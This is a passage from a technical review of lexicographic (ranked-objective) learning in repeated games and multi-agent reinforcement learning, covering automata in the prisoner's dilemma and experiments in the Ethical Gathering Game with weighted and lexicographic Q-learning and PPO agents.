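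Suppose a few grim triggers enter a population that always defects. Against a defector, a grim trigger loses one round and then defects too, so both average 1. Against another grim trigger, it averages 3. In Binmore and Samuelson's order, the second criterion is the payoff against entrants, so the grim triggers win. In the standard order, the second criterion is the number of states, so they lose because they have two and a defector has one.

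The difference is whether the newcomers' share or the complexity cost is treated as more negligible. Suppose each state costs 0.01 per round and a share s of the population are grim triggers. Before complexity costs, they earn 2s more per round than the defectors, but their costs are 0.01 higher, so they spread only if s is above 0.5%. The standard definition favours the defectors because it holds the cost fixed and makes the newcomers as rare as necessary. Binmore and Samuelson in effect hold the newcomers' share fixed and make the cost as small as necessary, which favours the grim triggers. Discounting has a similar effect to a complexity cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a grim trigger loses about 0.01 per round against a defector because of the first round, so very rare cooperators fail even if states have no cost.

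Cooperative machines also fail the standard test because of machines that Binmore and Samuelson call "toothless". These behave exactly like the established machine when they meet it or each other, but they don't punish defection. Nothing stops them from becoming more common by chance, and a defector can then exploit them.

In *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, Cooper (1996) replaces the ranking with a small but finite cost per state and finds that a wide range of outcomes becomes stable, from almost full cooperation to mutual defection. Volij argues that Binmore and Samuelson's result depends more on the definition of stability than on the ranking. The standard definition selects constant defection with either kind of cost, while Cooper's weaker definition, which permits newcomers that do equally well, allows the wide range with either kind. Volij's argument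 seems right, since changing only the order of the criteria reverses the result for grim trigger.

These definitions don't describe how a population changes over time. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, makes this objection to Binmore and Samuelson, and adds that ranked preferences are hard to build into continuous dynamics. Schlag therefore uses a small finite cost for each machine state and a process in which machines with above-average payoffs become more common. A population that always defects can resist any sufficiently small invasion, but the largest invasion it can resist shrinks to zero as the players become more patient and the cost per state falls.

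Tat-for-Tit can persist alongside similar machines that never punish if the population already contains a third type, which exploits partners that don't punish but ends up cooperating with those that do. These exploiters keep the non-punishing machines rare. Cooperation lasts because the exploiters remain in the population and keep punishment worthwhile.

### From machines to learning agents

In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári name repeated games as a possible application of ranked objectives, but the only game they test is tic-tac-toe. Their learner tries first to win or draw and second to finish quickly, against opponents that play a fixed mixture of optimal and random moves. In an exhaustive search of the positions it could reach, it avoided losing in 85% to 100% of the final ones, compared with about 75% for a learner without the second objective.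 Gábor and colleagues attribute the advantage to exploration, because the second objective made untried moves look attractive. The other learner did about as well when they made it explore more. The second objective could do no harm here, since the opponents never adapted to the learner.

The results on machines mostly concern equilibrium or selection, so we can't infer from them what a reinforcement learner would do. Volij analyses the process closest to a learning rule. In every period, each member of a population looks at a sample of the machines that others used in the last period and switches to a lexicographic best reply, breaking ties at random. If the number of states per machine is capped, then with probability one the whole population ends up always defecting. The proof shows only that a suitable run of chance events will happen eventually, so cooperation could last a very long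 time first. The agents also compute their best replies exactly, while a reinforcement learner has to discover them by trial and error.

Unlike these players, a learning agent may have no threat of punishment to lose. It can punish only if it remembers what its partner did, and a policy that depends only on the current state of the environment has no such memory unless that state records past actions. Even an agent that can punish gets no data on how well its punishment works if its partner never defects, so its response to defection may change by accident during training. A second-tier objective that rewards simplicity makes this change systematic by favouring simpler policies.

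Exploration has the opposite effect, because it makes agents use states they would otherwise never visit. Suppose A and B both use Tat-for-Tit and act at random in 1% of rounds. If A defects by accident, B returns to its defecting state and waits for A to defect once more before cooperating again. Tat-for-Tit makes A do so two rounds later. A version of A without the defecting state would keep cooperating and earn nothing until its next accidental defection, on average 200 rounds later. It would spend about half its time like this and average roughly 1.5 per round instead of nearly 3, so A has a strong tier-1 reason to keep the state. When exploration stops, the accidents stop too, and the state becomes redundant. Cooperation that looked stable throughout training could therefore fail afterwards if the agents keep simplifying their policies.

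Some theoretical results also suggest that uncertainty about the partner protects cooperation. Volij reports that Fudenberg and Maskin found that cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome in a version of the game where players make mistakes. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) proves that the folk theorem holds again when players are penalised for using memory but may randomise over machines.

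A designer could create such uncertainty by including a few defectors among the training partners. If 95% of A's partners use grim trigger and 5% always defect, grim trigger earns A an average of 2.90 per round and always cooperating earns 2.85. The punishment state now improves A's tier 1 score, so an agent with strictly ranked objectives will keep it. An agent with a slack of more than 0.05 could still delete it. The designer therefore needs either enough defectors to make the loss exceed the slack or a rule that stops tier 2 from simplifying the agent's response to defection.

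## What have experiments with lexicographic learners shown?

The main experiments with several lexicographic learners all use the same simulated world, the *Ethical Gathering Game* that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed. Agents that rank helping others above their own gain learn to help in this game. But helping is their best choice whatever the others do, so the game leaves out most of the difficulties that ranked objectives cause in theory.

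### The rules of the game

Two agents move around a four-by-three grid. Apples grow on three of the cells, and an agent picks an apple by stepping onto it. An empty apple cell has a 5% chance per step of growing a new apple, unless an agent is standing there. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. Agent 2 is more efficient, meaning it gets the apple when both step onto the same cell at once.

There is also a donation box, which holds up to 1, 5 or 15 apples depending on the version. In each step, an agent can move, stay where it is, donate an apple or take one from the box. It receives two separate rewards:

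| Event | Individual reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| A step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 | 0 |
| Picking an apple | +1 | 0 |
| Donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room | −1 | +0.7 |
| Taking from the box with 10 apples or more | 0 | −1 |

An agent with fewer than 10 apples can take from the box without an ethical penalty, and doing so helps it reach 10, when its individual penalty stops. In the intended outcome, agent 2 gathers 10 apples and then donates its surplus, while agent 1 takes apples from the box until it also has 10. Both then donate until the box is full, after which each gathers for itself. The donor never risks its survival, since it earns the ethical reward only for apples it doesn't need.

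### Turning the ranking into a weight

The ethical reward has two parts, a penalty for wrong actions and a bonus for praiseworthy ones. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy *ethical* if, given the other agents' policies, no other policy has a higher expected total on either part. An ethical policy is *best-ethical* if no other ethical policy does better on the agent's individual objective. A best-ethical equilibrium is therefore a lexicographic equilibrium with ethics on tier 1, except that each agent's policy must be optimal on both parts of tier 1 at once.

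The theorem that a finite weight can reproduce the ranking requires each agent to have a *best-ethically-dominant* policy, meaning one that is best-ethical whatever the other agents do. At a large enough weight w, these policies are also dominant for agents that maximise their individual reward plus w times their ethical reward. The proof considers any policy that is ethically worse than the dominant one against some behaviour of the other agents. A large enough w makes that policy worse overall against the same behaviour, so it can't be dominant. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so one finite weight can rule out all the ethically worse ones.

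Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest such weight, because too large a weight could make agents neglect their individual objective. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fix arbitrary policies for the other agents (here, standing still) and compute each agent's best-ethical policy with a single-agent lexicographic algorithm. If the policies are dominant, it doesn't matter which policies the others follow.
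2. Combine the results into a target joint policy.
3. Keep the other agents at the target, and find the smallest weight at which each agent's target policy is its best response.
4. Use the largest of these weights for everyone.

Step 3 assumes that an agent needs the strongest incentive when the others already behave ethically. This makes sense if only some of the agents have to act, because an agent is then most tempted to leave the work to others. For example, one passer-by is enough to save a drowning child.

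With a five-apple box, agent 1 needs a weight w of 2.6 and agent 2 needs 1.6, so both get 2.6. The weights for boxes of 1 and 15 apples are 2.2 and 1.9. A donation immediately earns 0.7w − 1, which is positive for any w above 1.43. The computed weights are probably higher than 1.43 because a donation also takes up a step that the agent could spend gathering.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue only informally that the game meets the theorem's condition. Their argument is more convincing for donations than for gathering, because an agent with a surplus earns the same for donating whatever the other agent does in that step. When gathering, an agent's best move can depend on the other agent's policy. Suppose agent 1 stands next to two apples and agent 2 is about to step onto one of them. Agent 1 should go for the apple that agent 2 leaves, so no single policy is best in every case.

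Strictly speaking, there is also no ethical policy here, because no policy has both the most bonuses and the fewest penalties. An agent with a surplus could repeatedly take an apple out of a full box and put it back, adding 0.7 to its bonuses and 1 to its penalties each time. The learners avoid this problem because they add bonuses and penalties together, so each round lowers their total by 0.3.

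However, the size of the bonus matters when the parts are added together. With a bonus of 2.34, each round of moving apples in and out of the box would earn 1.34, so a learner that put this sum first would repeat it forever. This is contrary to the claim by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a bonus of 2.34 would lead to the same equilibria.

### Results with weighted rewards

In the main experiment, each agent ran ordinary Q-learning on the weighted sum for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps with the trained policies. The table gives the average number of apples at the end.

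| Version | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | In the box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rewards | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The Gini ratio used here measures inequality between two agents as the difference between their apples divided by the sum. Its fall from 0.60 to 0.28 reflects real redistribution, since agent 1 ends up with seven more apples than it had without ethical rewards. The later falls occur because both agents lose apples and agent 2 loses more. As the box grows from 1 apple to 15, agent 1 loses about 3 apples and agent 2 about 13, while almost 15 apples lie unused in the box.

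Survival is a clearer success. Even the smallest box keeps both agents alive in every simulation, because agent 1 can keep emptying it while agent 2 refills it. However, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't mention repeating the training, so the table may not show how much the results depend on chance during training.

### Q-learning with the ranking itself

These agents maximised a weighted sum, so they were not lexicographic learners. In a further test with the five-apple box, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave each agent the two rewards separately and had it learn independently with lexicographic Q-learning.

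When both agents ranked the ethical reward first, they always survived and filled the box, as the weighted agents had. But agent 2 ended up with roughly 16 apples, instead of 21 in the weighted version. When both ranked the individual reward first, they didn't use the box and only agent 2 survived. This is expected under a strict order, because a donation then lowers the tier 1 reward by a point and no ethical bonus can make up for it.

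Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attribute the five missing apples to using a single-agent algorithm with several learners, where it isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. But the weighted agents also used a single-agent algorithm. And if each agent has a dominant policy in the ranked game, as they argue, what the other agent is learning shouldn't matter much.

The filter on actions may be a better explanation. Once the box is full, moving towards an apple and moving away from it have almost the same ethical value. If the tolerance is too small, noise in the estimates determines which of these moves pass the filter, leaving few actions to rank by the individual objective. Agent 2 would then waste steps when it should be gathering for itself. On this reading, the learners learned the ethical objective well but were poor at using the individual objective to break ties.

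### Lexicographic PPO against a weighted sum

*Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning* (Torquet Luna, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, replaces Q-tables with neural networks. Each agent runs its own lexicographic version of PPO. For comparison, other agents run ordinary PPO on a weighted sum with an ethical weight of 10. The grid is the same and the box holds five apples, but agent 0 is now the efficient agent. It succeeds in 85% of its attempts to pick an apple, while agent 1 succeeds in 20%. Every failed attempt destroys the apple.

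Torquet Luna trained each method 20 times, using a different random seed and 25 million steps each time, and ran 1,000 simulations with each trained pair.

| Result over 20,000 simulations | Lexicographic | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 doesn't survive | 13 | 18 |
| Agent 1 doesn't survive | 15 | 24 |
| Box not full at the end | 18 | 30 |
| Average steps until agent 0 has 10 apples | 108 | 111 |
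| Average steps until agent 1 has 10 apples | 209 | 207 |
| Donations agent 1 misses per simulation | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Torquet Luna concludes that the two methods learn very similar policies, with the lexicographic one slightly better at survival. The similarity is clear, since agents fail to survive in about one simulation in a thousand under either method. The difference in survival is doubtful, because a single training run accounts for about half the failures under each method. Under the weighted method, one run produced 10 of agent 0's 18 failures and 13 of agent 1's 24. Under the lexicographic method, one run produced 7 of 13 and 7 of 15. Without the worst run for each method, agents 0 and 1 have 6 and 8 failures under the lexicographic method and 8 and 11 under the weighted one.

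The significance tests in the thesis have the same problem. They treat the 20,000 simulations as independent, but each method produced only 20 pairs of policies, and the results of all simulations with one pair depend on that pair's peculiarities. The table below compares the published t-statistics, ignoring their signs, with values recalculated from the averages of the 20 training runs. A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

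| Difference between the methods | t from 20,000 simulations | t from 20 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 0's total reward | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| Agent 1's total reward | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Donations missed by agent 1 | 13.0 | 1.9 |

Agent 0 earned 3.9 points more under the lexicographic method, and agent 1 earned 2.5 points less. Only the first difference still looks significant, and a single value of 2.5 is weak evidence among seven such comparisons. Almost all the missed donations came from 4 of the 20 weighted runs.

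### How lexicographic was it?

PPO updates a policy using *advantages*, which estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Torquet Luna's learner combines the advantages for the two objectives into one:

combined advantage = (1.0 + λ) · ethical advantage + 0.5 · individual advantage

After each batch of data, the learner compares its latest loss on the ethical objective with the average of its recent losses. If the difference is large, λ becomes 2.5 times that difference. If it is small or negative, λ is zero.

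This is an adaptive weighted sum, and it enforces the ranking less firmly than the method it builds on, that of Skalse and colleagues. Their multiplier responds to a shortfall on tier 1, whereas λ responds to fluctuations in the loss, so λ can be zero while the ethical return is low but steady. The learner then weights ethical advantage twice as heavily as individual advantage, and will trade one unit of the first for two of the second.

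The true ratio was probably higher. Agent 0's average ethical return is 102, which at 0.7 per donation would mean 146 donations in a run of 500 steps. Three apple cells can grow only about 75 apples in that time. The return makes sense if it includes the ethical weight of 10 that Torquet Luna lists among the environment's settings. In that case, agent 0 makes about 15 donations, enough to fill the box and supply nearly all of the 10 apples that agent 1 needs.

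In that case, the lexicographic learners also trained on ethical rewards multiplied by 10, and the ratio was at least 20 to 1 unless the program rescales the advantages before combining them. This weakens Torquet Luna's argument that with this method the designer doesn't need to find a weight.

It also changes the meaning of the comparison, because the total reward is then the individual reward plus 10 times the ethical reward, which is what the weighted learners maximise. If agent 0 scores lower on this total when trained to maximise it, the likely reason is less successful training. Torquet Luna searched extensively for good coefficients in the lexicographic update and lowered that method's learning rates and its incentive to explore, while the weighted learners kept their settings from earlier work. One aim of the search was to make the lexicographic agents' ethical results resemble those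 of the weighted agents, so the similarity between the methods is partly due to the tuning.

Neither method produced an agent that took apples from the box without needing them. But these simulations excluded any action that the policy gave a probability below 10%, so an agent that would otherwise have taken an unneeded apple one time in 20 was counted as never taking one.

The reward rule offers a sharper test of whether the learners put ethics first. In Torquet Luna's version, an agent with exactly 10 apples earns 0.7 for donating one. It then has nine, so it may take the apple back without a penalty and donate it again. An agent that ranked the ethical reward strictly first would repeat this for the rest of the run, however hungry it became. Agent 0 made about 15 donations per run, far too few for this strategy. Either the program follows the original rule, which requires more than 10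 apples, or both methods stopped far short of the best possible ethical return.

The training curves fit the ranking better. Agent 0's ethical return levels off after about 14 million steps, while its total reward keeps improving until about 20 million. A lexicographic learner should make progress in this order, but Torquet Luna did not record the two returns separately for the weighted learners, so those learners may have improved in the same order.

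Torquet Luna also tried to use the published code for the single-agent algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, but it didn't reproduce the results in their paper, and the agent earned no rewards. Some of the code's software libraries were out of date, and contacting the authors didn't solve the problem. The thesis therefore tests Torquet Luna's own adaptation, so we can learn little from its results about how the original algorithm would perform among several learners.

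### Five agents on a larger map

The weight calculation of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assumes that agents see the whole grid and have dominant policies. In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that these assumptions hardly hold in larger and more realistic environments. They therefore define an *ε-best-ethical equilibrium*, in which each agent's ethical return is within ε of the best it could achieve, and its individual return is within ε of the best among all policies that meet the ethical requirement.

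This amounts to slack on both tiers, so an exact best-ethical equilibrium may fail to be an approximate one. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an agent could gain 5 points of individual return by giving up 0.1 points of ethical return. If it doesn't, its individual return is 5 points below the best permitted one, so the joint policy doesn't qualify as an approximate equilibrium.

*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) applies the approximate method to five agents on a map of 16 by 32 cells. Each agent sees only the 9-by-9 area around it and needs 15 apples. The box holds 10 apples. Two efficient agents always succeed in picking an apple, while the other three often fail.

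No lexicographic learner takes part. Instead, the researchers train PPO agents with an ethical weight of 10 and treat the result as the ranked outcome. They also train agents with a weight of zero, and then calculate the weight at which each agent would be indifferent between the two outcomes. For agent 5, the individual and ethical returns are −164.65 and 15.33 with the high weight, and −125.33 and −0.28 with no weight. The calculation is:

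−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w, so w ≈ 2.52

Agent 5 needs the highest weight, which is 2.6 after adding a small margin. The three inefficient agents need no incentive, because their individual returns are already higher when everyone behaves ethically.

| Ethical weight | All five survive | Box full at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.6 | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% |

Raising the weight from zero to 2.6 lowers the individual returns of the two efficient agents by 32 and 13 points and raises those of the other three by 176 to 237 points each. All five agents also have higher individual returns at 2.6 than at 10, which supports the search for a small weight and suggests that the weight of 10 in Torquet Luna's comparison may have worsened the weighted agents' performance.

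### A lexicographic group as the reference

A companion paper by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, uses a lexicographic learner. Its algorithm, MALPPO, extends the lexicographic PPO of Skalse and colleagues to several agents. During training, a shared critic receives all agents' observations, but each agent acts on its own. The game again has five agents, and it has more than 10⁶⁴ possible states. Each agent needs 40 apples, and the box holds 15. Two agents are efficient in one version of the game, and four are in the other.

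The researchers use the lexicographic group as a reference for choosing a weight. They try a weight between 0 and 10, train agents on the weighted sum, and accept the weight if the group's total ethical return is within 4 points of the reference. They then halve the interval and repeat, which takes six training runs for each version. The search ends at 2.5 with two efficient agents and at 1.72 with four. New agents then learn independently with these weights. Without ethical rewards, all five agents survive in 10% of simulations with two efficient agents and in 66% with four.

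The table compares the reference group with the final weighted agents. The totals are sums of the average returns that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report for each agent.

| | Lexicographic group | Weighted agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Two efficient agents** | | |
| All five survive | 100% | 100% |
| Total ethical return | 40.2 | 37.8 |
| Total individual return | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| Lowest individual return | −8.0 | −10.4 |
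| **Four efficient agents** | | |
| All five survive | 99% | 98% |
| Total ethical return | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| Total individual return | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Lowest individual return | −7.9 | −18.1 |

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that the weighted agents achieve better individual returns than the reference. The efficient agents do on average, but the inefficient ones do worse, and the total return is lower in both versions. When four agents are efficient, the one inefficient agent loses 10 points. The researchers explain that the efficient agents learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the others.

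These results seem to favour ranking more than Torquet Luna's do, but they don't isolate its effect. The lexicographic agents shared one policy network and one critic, while each weighted agent had its own. Sharing a network lets an inefficient agent benefit from what the efficient ones learn, and this alone could explain the better results. A fair test would train lexicographic and weighted agents with the same architecture and repeat the training several times.

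The test for accepting a weight is also lenient towards individual agents because it uses the group's total, so one agent's surplus can offset another's shortfall. With two efficient agents, the average ethical return of the inefficient ones falls from 1.68 for the reference agents to 0.63 for the final agents, yet the total stays well within the limit of 4 points.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues train a lexicographic group and then replace it with weighted agents because they take the perspective of someone who designs the environment but doesn't control the agents in it. Such a designer can change the rewards but can't make the agents respect a ranking, since other people may bring agents with any learning algorithm. The experiment with lexicographic Q-learning shows the risk, because agents with the same two rewards let agent 1 starve when they ranked those rewards in the opposite order.

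### Ethics without strategic conflict

The main limit of all these experiments is that the game is designed to make ethical behaviour the best choice. An agent with a surplus receives 0.7 for donating an apple whether or not anyone needs it, and loses 1 for taking an unneeded apple whatever the others do. The other agents affect its ethical reward only indirectly, by filling or emptying the box and by competing for apples. Each agent can therefore learn when to donate without predicting the others or responding to changes in their behaviour.

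This removes the difficulty that arises in matching pennies with a bonus and in the shared-hazard game, where the best action on tier 1 depends on the other agent. A partner also can't exploit a donor as it could in the donation game, because the donor gives up only apples it doesn't need, the size of the box limits how many it gives, and its ethical reward doesn't depend on getting anything back.

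The conflict would return if the rewards were changed slightly so that each agent received its ethical reward only at the end of a run, and only if everyone had survived. With two efficient agents, donations from one might be enough to keep everyone alive. The other could then keep its surplus without any loss on tier 1, as in the shared-hazard game. If each expected the other to donate, an inefficient agent would die. An experiment with these rewards could test whether lexicographic learners take turns, cycle or settle on one permanent donor, and whether unequal slack determines which agent donates.

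The evidence also comes from a single circle of researchers. Rodriguez-Soto is an author of every paper on the game described here and co-supervised Torquet Luna's thesis. In *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues plan to try other games, but say that researchers will first have to build them because multi-agent environments with ethical objectives don't yet exist.

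*LPPG-RL* lists applications of lexicographic reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, but the methods they use have to check every available action, so they can't handle continuous steering and braking.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* presents lexicographic conflict-based search, a planner that finds optimal joint paths under ranked costs for robots that share a space. The planner involves no learning, but researchers could use it as a benchmark by running independent lexicographic learners on the same maps and measuring how far they fall short of the planned solution at each priority level.
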